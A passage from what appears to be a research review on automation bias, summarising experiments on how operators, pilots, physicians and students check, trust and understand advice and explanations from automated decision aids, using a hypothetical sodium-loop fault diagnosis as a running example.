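Averages may also hide people who do become careless. In another AutoCAMS experiment, 32 engineering students each worked two long sessions a week apart, and the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the second. Sixteen students met it during the day, and seven of them accepted it. Those seven had checked less and less as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, opening 75.5% of the necessary readings on average. The nine who caught the error had stayed careful throughout and averaged 94.9%. On the wrong diagnosis itself,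 the seven opened 61.5% of the necessary readings and the nine opened 100%. The groups are tiny, but the results fit the idea that the positive loop develops in some people and barely affects others.

That experiment was mainly about sleep loss. The other 16 students saw the wrong diagnosis in the early morning, after more than 20 hours awake, and only one of them accepted it. The students as a group also checked more when tired. They opened 97% of the necessary readings at night, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis at night. They probably knew they were likely to make mistakes and took extra care.

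The students checked more carefully at night, but they rated that session as more effortful and responded more slowly to the communication icon, one of their secondary tasks. After using the most automated aid at night, they also had more trouble managing faults when they had to work without it. The result shows that people can check more thoroughly when they feel at risk, even if the aid has not changed. It does not justify long shifts, because the students were volunteers working a single night in a fairly quiet simulation.

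### Pilots, prescribers and visible evidence

The AutoCAMS participants were engineering students with a few hours of practice. They resembled plant operators in background and knew the simulation well, but they had no professional experience and nobody's safety depended on them. Studies of professionals can show whether over-reliance is mainly due to inexperience, though they seldom record checks in as much detail.

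Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, which call for different responses. Another also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when its information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended an action. Many errors occurred because pilots followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

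This result differs from that of the 56-student experiment, where the most automated aid produced no more wrong acceptances than the simplest, but the tasks were not equivalent. All three versions of the AutoCAMS aid gave a complete diagnosis and differed in the help they gave afterwards. In the icing study, one aid left pilots to choose the response, while the other recommended one. A recommendation may do more harm when it replaces a decision the operator would otherwise have had to think through.

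Experienced pilots also seem to look at information without taking it in. In a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, which Manzey and colleagues cite, pilots made errors about the flight computer's mode even when eye tracking showed that they had looked at the display indicating it. Eye tracking records attention more directly than a click does, but it also can't show whether someone took in the value they looked at.

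Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found a similar balance of benefit and harm in medicine. Medical students used a simulated prescribing system that warned them about unsafe prescriptions. The researchers told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should double-check with a drug reference. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, which summarises the results, reports that correct alerts reduced errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, while incorrect ones increased errors by 86.6%, despite the researchers' warning and the available drug reference.

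Keeping the evidence permanently in view does not seem to be enough either. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight task. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and indicated which button to press. The gauges and map were always on the screen, and the researchers told those with the monitor that these instruments were completely accurate but the monitor was not.

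The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the monitor, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They thought it was wrong about three times as often as it was, yet they still followed most of its bad instructions. Correcting their beliefs would have given them a reason to rely on it more.

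Overall, students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with the monitor and 83.7 without it. No reading was hidden, so the effort of opening one cannot explain the errors. Students only had to glance at another part of the screen, but the joystick task demanded constant attention.

### Instructions, warnings and a second person

If complacency is mainly a matter of attention, telling people to check may have little effect unless it changes what they attend to. Skitka tested several remedies on the same flight task with 144 students. Some worked alone and others worked in pairs, with one flying and the other helping to monitor the instruments while doing multiplication problems. In half of the sessions, every automated instruction included the word "Verify".

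Neither the partner nor the prompt reduced errors. Two people watched the same gauges, but each may have relied on the other to spot problems, and the second person also had to do the arithmetic. The prompt appeared on every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide which ones to check more closely.

Training made some difference. Students who were told only that they could verify the monitor's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six bad ones. Students who were told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, a difference too small to be reliable. A third group was also told to verify every instruction, and learned about the errors people tend to make with automated aids. These students followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other groups.

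Parasuraman and Manzey state in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-prepared students followed more than two bad instructions out of six. But a reduction of a third would be valuable in a control room, and the early failure in the 88-student AutoCAMS experiment seems to have produced a larger one.

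A more recent test used recruitment, a task that allows time for reading. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose suitable job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Some received only general information about the system, some learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. They then measured how intensively each person verified the recommendations.

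People who learned about possible errors verified more. The researchers had expected that reminding people of their responsibility would increase verification, but it did not. People who verified more also tended to select more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, and conscientious people may be better at both.

The recruitment and flight experiments both suggest that telling people how the system can go wrong is more useful than reminding them of their duty to check. But a general warning can also fail, as it did for the students who had never seen the AutoCAMS aid miss a fault. The most promising preparation for a plant operator is probably a simulator session in which the aid misses one fault and misdiagnoses another, and the operator has to discover both errors.

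## Whether opening an explanation shows understanding

Some AutoCAMS students opened every reading they needed and still could not report what the readings showed. The same could easily happen with a written explanation, because the operator has to follow an argument as well as take in a number.

### From opening to use

Suppose the operator of the sodium loop clicks to open the program's explanation for the diagnosis that temperature sensor TC 117 is faulty. That click can be mistaken for any of five things, each of which needs its own measurement.

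| Step | In the sodium example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The operator presses the button and the reasons appear | A log of the press and of what the screen displayed |
| Looking | The operator's eyes rest on the text | Eye tracking |
| Reading | The operator takes in that five residuals are active | Asking what the text said, including a detail the operator could not guess |
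| Understanding | The operator grasps why this pattern points to TC 117 | Asking what the program would conclude from a different pattern |
| Using | The reasons affect whether the operator accepts the diagnosis | Varying the reasons at random and comparing the decisions |

Use is the hardest step to establish for an individual operator, because someone who reads the reasons and accepts the diagnosis might have accepted it anyway. In a simulator, researchers could show every operator the same diagnosis but give half of them sound reasons and the other half reasons with an obvious gap. If the two groups accept the diagnosis equally often, the reasons probably had little effect on the decision.

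An operator can also use an explanation without understanding it, for instance by accepting a diagnosis because the text is full of figures and looks thorough.

In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a similar chain for airline pilots, running from fixation (resting the eyes on an instrument) through awareness, understanding and projection to action. They suggest that the right action may be the best single piece of evidence, since a pilot who takes it has probably completed the earlier steps. This works when the pilot has to think of the action, but less well for automated advice, because an operator can accept a correct diagnosis without completing any of the earlier steps.

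### Clicks and understanding in a fairness tool

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang et al., 2026) compared how people used a tool with how well they understood it. The tool, FairAware, is a dashboard for judging whether an algorithm that suggests job vacancies treats different groups fairly. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in disadvantages for women, older people and people who did not speak the local language. For each group, the dashboard showed four measures of fairness and a score that combined them. One measure, the impact ratio, divides the rate at which a group receives suggestions by the rate for the most favoured group. Hovering over a measure showed a one-sentence explanation, and clicking on the measure opened a graph of the data.

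The researchers recruited 70 participants online, 35 of them working in human resources and 35 looking for jobs. After a tutorial, the participants took a test on the measures and then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks. They had to find the group that suffered most from a bias, set the weights of the four measures in the overall score, and look for the cause of the bias. Then they retook the test.

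The test had nine questions worth 12.5 points in total. Factual questions, such as what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, carried 16% of the marks. Questions about predicting the system's behaviour carried 36%, and questions that people had to answer in their own words, such as how the tool calculated the overall score, carried 48%. Six of the nine questions were open-ended, because people can guess or recognise a multiple-choice answer that they could not have produced. Participants also rated their own understanding and their workload.

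The median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Some of it may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The numbers of hovers, clicks and page visits did not predict people's scores. A sample of 70 would probably have revealed a strong relationship but could have missed a weak one.

Verheyden and colleagues suggest that hover counts fail to predict test scores because some people hover over a measure out of curiosity and others out of confusion. Suppose ten curious people hover 40 times each and average 60% on the test, while ten confused people also hover 40 times each and average 25%. Together they average 42.5%. If everyone who hovers only 15 times also averages 42.5%, the number of hovers doesn't predict the score, even though each group hovered for a definite reason.

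This interpretation is plausible, and participants' comments give it some support, but the software did not record why anyone hovered. Some participants explored everything. Others rushed through the tutorial and, when unsure later, went back to a page of general definitions instead of opening the explanations beside the figures.

Asking people whether they understood would not have solved the problem, because their ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their test scores (ρ = 0.26). The ratings correlated much more strongly with how familiar people had felt with fairness measures beforehand (ρ = 0.51). Opinions about particular features were no more reliable. Seven people named a graph of possible causes as the most helpful part of the tool, but only two of them used it for its intended task. Five others found the graph hard to interpret but answered the test question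 about it correctly.

Good decisions were not evidence of understanding either. In the first task, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for the attribute they had chosen. Time spent on the task predicted success (p = 0.011), but test scores did not. The worst dashboard scores were visible at a glance, so participants could find the right group without knowing what those scores measured.

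The task had no consequences for the participants, and FairAware's explanations defined its measures instead of giving reasons for a particular recommendation. Clicks might be more informative when an experienced operator opens the reasons for one diagnosis, but someone would have to show that.

### Dwell time and eye tracking

Dwell time can mean how long an item stays open or how long a person's eyes rest on it. A click log records only the first, which is most useful for ruling out a full reading. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 120-word explanation takes 30 seconds, so an operator who closes it after four seconds has not read it all. A long opening is harder to interpret. A short look can be a sign of skill, as Mumaw and Billman cite research suggesting that expert pilots take in information from an instrument more quickly.

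Eye tracking shows whether the person looked at all, so it can reveal neglect that a click log would miss. In *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, Jarvis compared where airline crews looked with the autopilot on and off. With it on, the average time the flying pilot spent looking at the attitude display, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, fell from 212.8 to 47.8 seconds. The monitoring pilot did not make up for this, and also looked at the display less, for 39.8 seconds instead of 58.5. Both pilots spent more time looking at the navigation display.

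Pilots can look at a display without taking it in. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation given before the results were ready, Mumaw (2000) describes a Boeing 747-400 simulator study he ran with Sarter and Wickens. Twenty airline pilots flew a one-hour simulated trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded the pilots' actions as well as their eye movements, then tested their knowledge of the automation.

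During the cruise, the researchers put the automation into a mode that would not begin the descent when it was due. According to Mumaw and Billman, four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was on in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it, and many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised. The eye tracker could not show whether a pilot had failed to take in the mode or had read it correctly without knowing what it would do. These two problems need different remedies, perhaps a clearer display for the first and better training for the second, so the researchers also asked the pilots how each mode behaved.

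Gaze and attention can differ in other ways. A pilot may stare at an instrument while thinking about a holiday or listening to a complicated radio message. Conversely, a pilot can notice through peripheral vision that the airspeed is changing quickly without looking straight at the indicator.

Only a few eye-tracking studies involve explanations. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tested explanations that people could open on request. They asked 56 medical students and doctors to judge whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. An AI system gave advice on each X-ray and was wrong on six. Half the participants also had a button that opened a card describing where to look and what to look for.

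When the advice was wrong, participants with the button moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray 8.52 times per case, compared with 6.04 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.12 seconds compared with 4.26). The card seems to have sent people back to the underlying evidence, which is encouraging. But Han and colleagues point out that gaze does not show understanding and that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty. Participants with the button correctly rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% without it, but the researchers did not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. They also lacked enough detail about individual clicks to isolate the cases in which someone had opened the card.

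*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians as they received drug-dose advice with four kinds of explanation on the same screen. How often physicians looked at an explanation did not correlate with how useful they later rated it, and the number of fixations was not clearly related to how far the advice changed the dose. With 19 participants, the study could have missed moderate relationships.

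Researchers sometimes use gaze to measure trust as well. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* reports that people who trust automation less tend to look at it more often, but that results based on the pattern of eye movements have been inconsistent.

### Asking what the operator knows

In a simulator, an instructor can pause the task, hide the screen and ask about the situation. The operator of the sodium loop might have to say whether the temperature next to TC 117 is rising. A correct answer shows that the operator knows what the temperature is doing at that moment, wherever they learned it, but not that they know what this implies, so a second question should ask what will happen next. The questions can also change the behaviour they measure, since an operator who expects to be asked about temperatures will watch them. Asking at the end avoids the interruption, but people may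 have forgotten what they knew by then. Mumaw and Billman recommend building the questions into normal work where possible, for example by having crew members tell each other what they notice and why they are acting.

Researchers can also ask the narrower question of what the opened item said, as Manzey and colleagues did with the AutoCAMS students. Three students reported the value that the aid's wrong diagnosis implied. If that value had been true, they would have answered correctly even without taking in the reading. A good question is therefore about something the operator could not work out from the advice.

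Prediction questions test understanding more directly. Verheyden and colleagues propose short pop-up questions, such as whether the overall fairness score would rise or fall if one measure got worse. For a fault-diagnosis program, the question might describe a new set of residuals and ask which sensor the program would identify as faulty. The cases need careful selection, because if the program has identified TC 117 all week, an operator can predict its next answer without knowing anything about residuals. Perfect predictions show that an operator understands the program, but the program may still be wrong about the plant.

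Researchers can also plant a flaw in an explanation and see who notices. For instance, the text might list a residual as active when the plot shows it is normal. An operator who reports the mismatch has read the explanation and compared it with the evidence. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues were similar, since the path to a wrong exit ran through a wall. In the 747 study, the researchers planted false information by changing the displayed flight mode, and very few of the pilots who looked at the planted problems corrected them.

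A planted flaw is a demanding test, and it needs some sound explanations for comparison. Suppose two operators each report eight of ten planted flaws, but one also objects to one of ten sound explanations and the other to seven. Counting only the flaws they caught would make them look equally good, although the second can hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. Operators should also report flaws separately from their decision on the diagnosis, because an operator who notices a faulty explanation may still sensibly accept the diagnosis if it is right.

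### Two operators with the same log

Suppose operators A and B both accept a correct diagnosis that TC 117 is faulty. The software records the same actions for each, and an instructor then asks a follow-up question.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's reasons open | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Trend from TC 117 open | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Trend from the neighbouring sensor open | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
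| Decision | Accepted | Accepted |
| If the neighbouring sensor had risen just as much, should the program still blame TC 117? | "No. Two sensors rising together would suggest that the sodium really was hotter." | "Yes. TC 117 would still be too high." |

A and B have identical scores for checking and for the decision, but only A has understood why the neighbouring sensor matters. B thinks a high reading is itself the fault. This difference could become dangerous if the sodium really did heat up and the program wrongly blamed TC 117. Both operators might open the same two trends, but A would see a reason to reject the diagnosis, while B would accept it because the reading was high.

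A bare "yes" or "no" would have been weaker evidence, because B could have guessed correctly half the time. Asking for a reason helps. Asking more questions also helps, because someone who guesses has about a 3% chance of getting five yes-or-no questions right.

A's answer shows understanding, but A may have learned how the sensors relate to each other years ago and gained nothing from the program's reasons. To find out whether the explanation taught operators anything, researchers would also have to test them beforehand, or compare them with a randomly chosen group who never saw it.

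### Operators who open nothing

An operator who accepts or rejects a diagnosis without opening the explanation may have recognised the fault from experience, seen the temperatures on another screen, or learned earlier where the program goes wrong. For example, an operator who discovered last year that the program confuses two neighbouring sensors while the pump is starting can immediately reject a diagnosis based on that error.

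The best example is a study by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician assessed six patients and chose doses of two treatments before seeing an AI system's recommendation, which was unsafe for two of the six.

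The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. They looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look clearly more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the chart and monitor more often. They had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before the advice appeared, so they could recognise an unsafe recommendation by comparing it with those doses. An analyst who saw only what they did afterwards might have wrongly concluded that they had failed to check the advice.

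The physicians had advantages that a control-room operator may lack, since they had no time pressure and the unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The gaze data came from only the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking equipment worked properly. Even so, the experiment shows that people can catch bad advice without consulting its explanation.

Skipping explanations can just as easily indicate overconfidence. In the FairAware study, several of the people who hurried through the tutorial overestimated how much they knew, and the group did not hurry because they already understood the tool. The questions used to tell A from B would help here too. An expert who opened nothing should be able to justify the decision and to reject a wrong diagnosis planted in a simulator.

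### What a log can establish alone

A log does support a firm conclusion in one case, when the operator never opened information they needed to verify the diagnosis. Suppose they needed the temperature on the far side of the heat exchanger and could get it only by opening its trend. If they never opened the trend, they did not verify the diagnosis, even if they were an expert and the diagnosis was right.

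This holds only if the reading was necessary and the operator had not already seen it or learned it elsewhere. Skipping the explanation does not support the same conclusion, because an operator can verify a diagnosis from the readings alone.

An operator who opened the trend had the chance to verify the diagnosis, but the log cannot show whether they understood what they saw.

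## Effects of hiding explanations on decisions, awareness and workload

Researchers cannot tell from the logs of a system that hides its explanations how operators would have decided if the reasons had stayed on the screen. They would need to give comparable people the same advice and vary how the reasons appear, which few have done. Most experiments on transparency compare a display that includes the automation's reasons with one that omits them, so they provide only indirect evidence about putting the reasons behind a button.

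### A button compared with a fixed sequence

*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of delivering explanations to participants who supervised several vehicles in a simulation with help from an automated agent. Participants either had to step through the agent's explanation in a fixed order or could request whatever information they needed. They trusted the system more when they could request information, and they performed as well or better.

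In that experiment, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants who could ask for information did so on 68% of trials. They also decided faster than those who followed the sequence, with similar accuracy.

Some of the time saved came from the design itself, since people who could request the explanation skipped the detail on about a third of trials. The result is a good reason to prefer a button to making everyone go through the explanation. But both versions required people to do something to see the reasons, so the experiment did not compare a button with a panel that is always open.

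### A button compared with a permanent display

Tatasciore and colleagues made that comparison. In their first experiment, 73 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 150 missions. The best choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied between missions, and rain or other conditions on the map could change a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender proposed a vehicle and was right 80% of the time. Students had up to 24 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle.

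The basic display showed the map, the vehicles' scores and the importance of each score. The detailed display added bar charts showing how the Recommender had calculated its own scores and which vehicle it rated higher on each. When its advice was wrong, it had left out a condition or miscalculated a condition's effect, and a student could find the error by comparing the charts with the map. The added charts were therefore an explanation, and the underlying evidence was always visible.

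Every student completed 50 missions under each of three arrangements: the basic display only, the detailed display always, or a choice between the two just before the advice appeared. Students accepted 88% of correct recommendations with the basic display, 92% with the detailed display and 91% when they could choose, and the last two did not differ reliably. The arrangement made no clear difference to how quickly students reached correct decisions or how often they rejected wrong advice, although each student saw only about ten wrong recommendations under each arrangement.

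Accepting more correct advice looks like an improvement, but people can achieve it just by agreeing more readily with everything. Researchers separate the two possibilities with a pair of measures from signal detection theory. If H is the share of correct advice a person accepts and F is the share of wrong advice they accept, then:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher d′ (sensitivity) means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a more negative c (bias) means a stronger tendency to agree. In the experiment, sensitivity did not change reliably. Bias went from −0.30 with the basic display to −0.48 with permanent detail and −0.42 when students could choose whether to see it, so the explanations mainly made students more likely to agree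 with the advice.

For example, suppose a program makes 100 diagnoses of the sodium loop, and 80 are right. Operators respond to them with and without the program's reasons on the screen, and rejecting a wrong diagnosis counts as a right decision.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct diagnoses accepted | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
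| Right decisions | 82 | 84 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Bias (c) | −0.45 | −0.95 |

With the reasons displayed, operators wrongly reject six fewer diagnoses and wrongly accept four more, so they make two more right decisions overall. However, over-reliance rises from 40% to 60%, and operators are no better at spotting errors. The plant is worse off with the reasons displayed if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

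When students could choose, they asked for the detailed display on only 39% of missions, although asking carried no penalty and the display appeared at once. Four of the 73 students always asked for it, and twelve never did, so those twelve received no explanation.

The others seem to have chosen fairly sensibly when to request detail. On a ten-point scale, they rated the difficulty of missions at 5.5 on average when they requested detail and 3.9 when they did not. But they requested it about as often on high-risk missions (40%) as on low-risk ones (37%), even though a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. If they were weighing the effort of checking against the loss it might prevent, they should have requested detail more often when the risk was high. Larger bonuses made people more careful in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but here the penalty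 for one bad mission out of 150 may have been too small to affect people's choices.

Students also rated the missions with a choice as more demanding, even though that part of the session was half as long as the rest. Deciding whether to look is itself a small task. The comparison block mixed the basic and detailed displays, so the ratings do not show whether choosing was more demanding than using the basic display, the detailed display, or both.

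In the second experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues recruited 88 other students and made the choice more like a real explanation button. The basic display appeared first, and students could click for the detail at any time while deciding. They clicked on 43% of missions; 21 students never clicked and 12 always did. Students accepted more correct advice with the button than with the basic display alone. They may have accepted slightly more still when the detail was always shown, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

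Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that people who chose to see an explanation would think harder about it and use the advice more accurately, but they found no evidence of this in either experiment. Hiding the explanation behind a button did no obvious harm either, but there was little accuracy to lose, because showing the detail permanently brought no overall gain. When the researchers pooled their studies using this task, permanent detail did improve accuracy, and it reduced workload and decision time. In a task where the explanation is that useful, people who ignore the button on most missions could miss those benefits.

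### Hiding the recommendation as well

A button can also hide the advice itself. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) included such a button as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before following an AI system. They analysed results from 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour.

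A simulated AI picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time. It suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. The two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed a note when the AI was uncertain. With the forcing designs, people had to click, make their own decision or wait 30 seconds before seeing them. For comparison, some people worked without any AI.

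| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% on the choice of which ingredient to remove. When removal and replacement were counted together, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had no AI did much better than either group that had its help.

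People also seem to have done worse with forcing designs when the AI was right. Overall, they did equally well with forcing designs and immediate display, but those with forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing designs and 72% with immediate display.

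The 48% figure combines all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it is not an estimate for the button alone. Even a separate figure for the button would be hard to apply to explanations on request, because someone who never clicked did not see the AI's suggestion and could hardly have followed it. In the sodium loop, the operator always sees the diagnosis and has to ask only for the reasons. Hiding the diagnosis too would force operators to think for themselves, but it would delay help when they need it quickly.

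Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, those people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate display and 29% with forcing designs. People who enjoy such thinking less improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%. On both choices combined, only the people who enjoy effortful thinking improved reliably.

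Later work has looked more closely at how people use the material they are given. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to complete writing tasks with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

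Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. People thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, though, so their opinions would have been a poor basis for choosing between the exercises. Doing both brought no clear benefit and may have been counterproductive. Operators in a plant simulator could try something similar by identifying which sensors a diagnosis assumes are working. However, Ghosh and colleagues did not test whether people should have to open the plan. A writer can also pause to answer questions more easily than an operator can while alarms are sounding.

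Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that the reader has to complete it. In their review of earlier research, Ghosh and colleagues report that partial explanations, and explanations of why the AI preferred one option to another, have reduced over-reliance. In some cases they also helped people learn without making their immediate decisions less accurate.

A partial explanation can mislead if the missing part is hard to work out. In the Argonne trial, a list of the five active residuals would not have been enough to single out TC 117. Working out the rest could be useful in training, but in live operation it could lead the operator to disregard a healthy sensor.

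### Permanent explanations and wrong advice

Permanently displaying the detail looked more beneficial in a larger experiment with the vehicle-selection task than in the two experiments that tested a button. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the detailed one. The Recommender's advice was right 75% of the time. With the detailed display, students accepted more of the correct advice, made correct decisions faster, trusted the Recommender more and rated their workload lower.

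Their sensitivity improved too, so this time they were not just agreeing more often. All of the improvement came from accepting correct advice they would otherwise have turned down, and they rejected no more of the wrong advice than before.

This may be because the charts helped students confirm good recommendations more than they helped them catch bad ones. The charts showed the adjusted scores, so a student who agreed with the inputs could confirm a good recommendation without doing the arithmetic. To catch a bad one, the student still had to compare the charts with the map and notice, for instance, that the rain symbol was missing.

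It is less clear why detail improved sensitivity in this experiment but not in the later ones. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect two features of their first experiment. Students saw a six-second preview of each mission, and the basic and detailed displays alternated unpredictably, which may have kept the students from developing a routine for using the charts. The researchers dropped both features in the second experiment but still found no overall benefit to accuracy. Chance may account for some of the difference.

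The 2024 experiment also tested whether people use reasons better when they know how confident the system is. About half of the students saw a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. On average, these students did no better than the others.

The labels did affect individual decisions. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and found the mission harder. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The researchers had expected students to turn to the charts when confidence was low, but the detailed display was no more helpful on these missions than on the others. If a system shows its reasons automatically when confidence drops, the operator may therefore become more doubtful without getting better at judging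 the advice.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* contrasts this result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. A confidence label helps more when it singles out advice that is usually wrong. The pilots' low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time, so they could do well by always rejecting it, and some reported doing that. The low-confidence advice given to the students was right 60% of the time, so following it was still the better choice unless they had found an error.

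### Navigators and nuclear crews

Students learning an unfamiliar task may use explanations differently from professionals. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields and found that situation awareness and performance tended to improve with more transparency. People who supervised automation or responded to its proposals gained these benefits without a higher workload, although results varied with the task and the kind of automation.

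Only six of the 17 experiments required people to respond to proposals. In one, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft, much like the advisory about aircraft A and B. The other 11 involved supervision or monitoring, where a person may benefit from knowing what the automation is doing without having to judge a recommendation.

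A 2020 experiment listed by Skraaning and colleagues does not fit the trend. People supervised a robot as it followed a path. Making the robot more transparent had no effect on their situation awareness and a large effect on only some aspects of their workload.

After the review, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 nautical navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings that displayed different amounts of its reasoning. The thesis that includes the experiment, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload.

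The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information the work requires, then developed the interface in workshops with five. This preparation may be one reason the navigators could use the extra information without finding the task harder. The task was to interpret what the system was doing, so the result is better evidence about awareness than about whether a navigator would stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

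The evidence from nuclear control rooms is divided. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale plant simulator. In the first two, crews performed better when they could see the automation that governs individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not reappear.

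Seeing that an interlock is active can immediately explain why a valve will not open, but to follow an automated procedure, the crew has to keep track of many steps and understand how each affects the plant. The separate displays may also have drawn attention away from the plant. Since the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was presented, the comparison cannot show which change was responsible. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent.

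A program that diagnoses faults falls between the two cases. It does not take control of the plant, but its reasoning can involve several steps and usually appears in its own panel. The experiments give some support for permanently displaying simple facts, such as which sensors the program has excluded, but less for keeping a long account of its reasoning on the screen.

### An army experiment with conflicting figures

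Vogl, Atchley and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about permanent displays in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 US Army aviators on a simulation with four simultaneous tasks: watching for warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. When a computer model estimated that an aviator had too much to do, the automation could take over one of the tasks.

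Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. A panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in during two of the sessions, and was absent in the other two. The researchers also varied whether the automation suggested taking a task and waited for the aviator to agree, or took the task automatically.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced situation awareness. They recommended leaving it off by default and offering it selectively or on request. The averages in their report only partly support this. The table below combines results from the two takeover methods and converts reversed scores back, so higher numbers mean better performance in every row except the first.

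| | Panel absent | Panel visible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workload questionnaire (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Warning-light score (0–100) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection of what would happen next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

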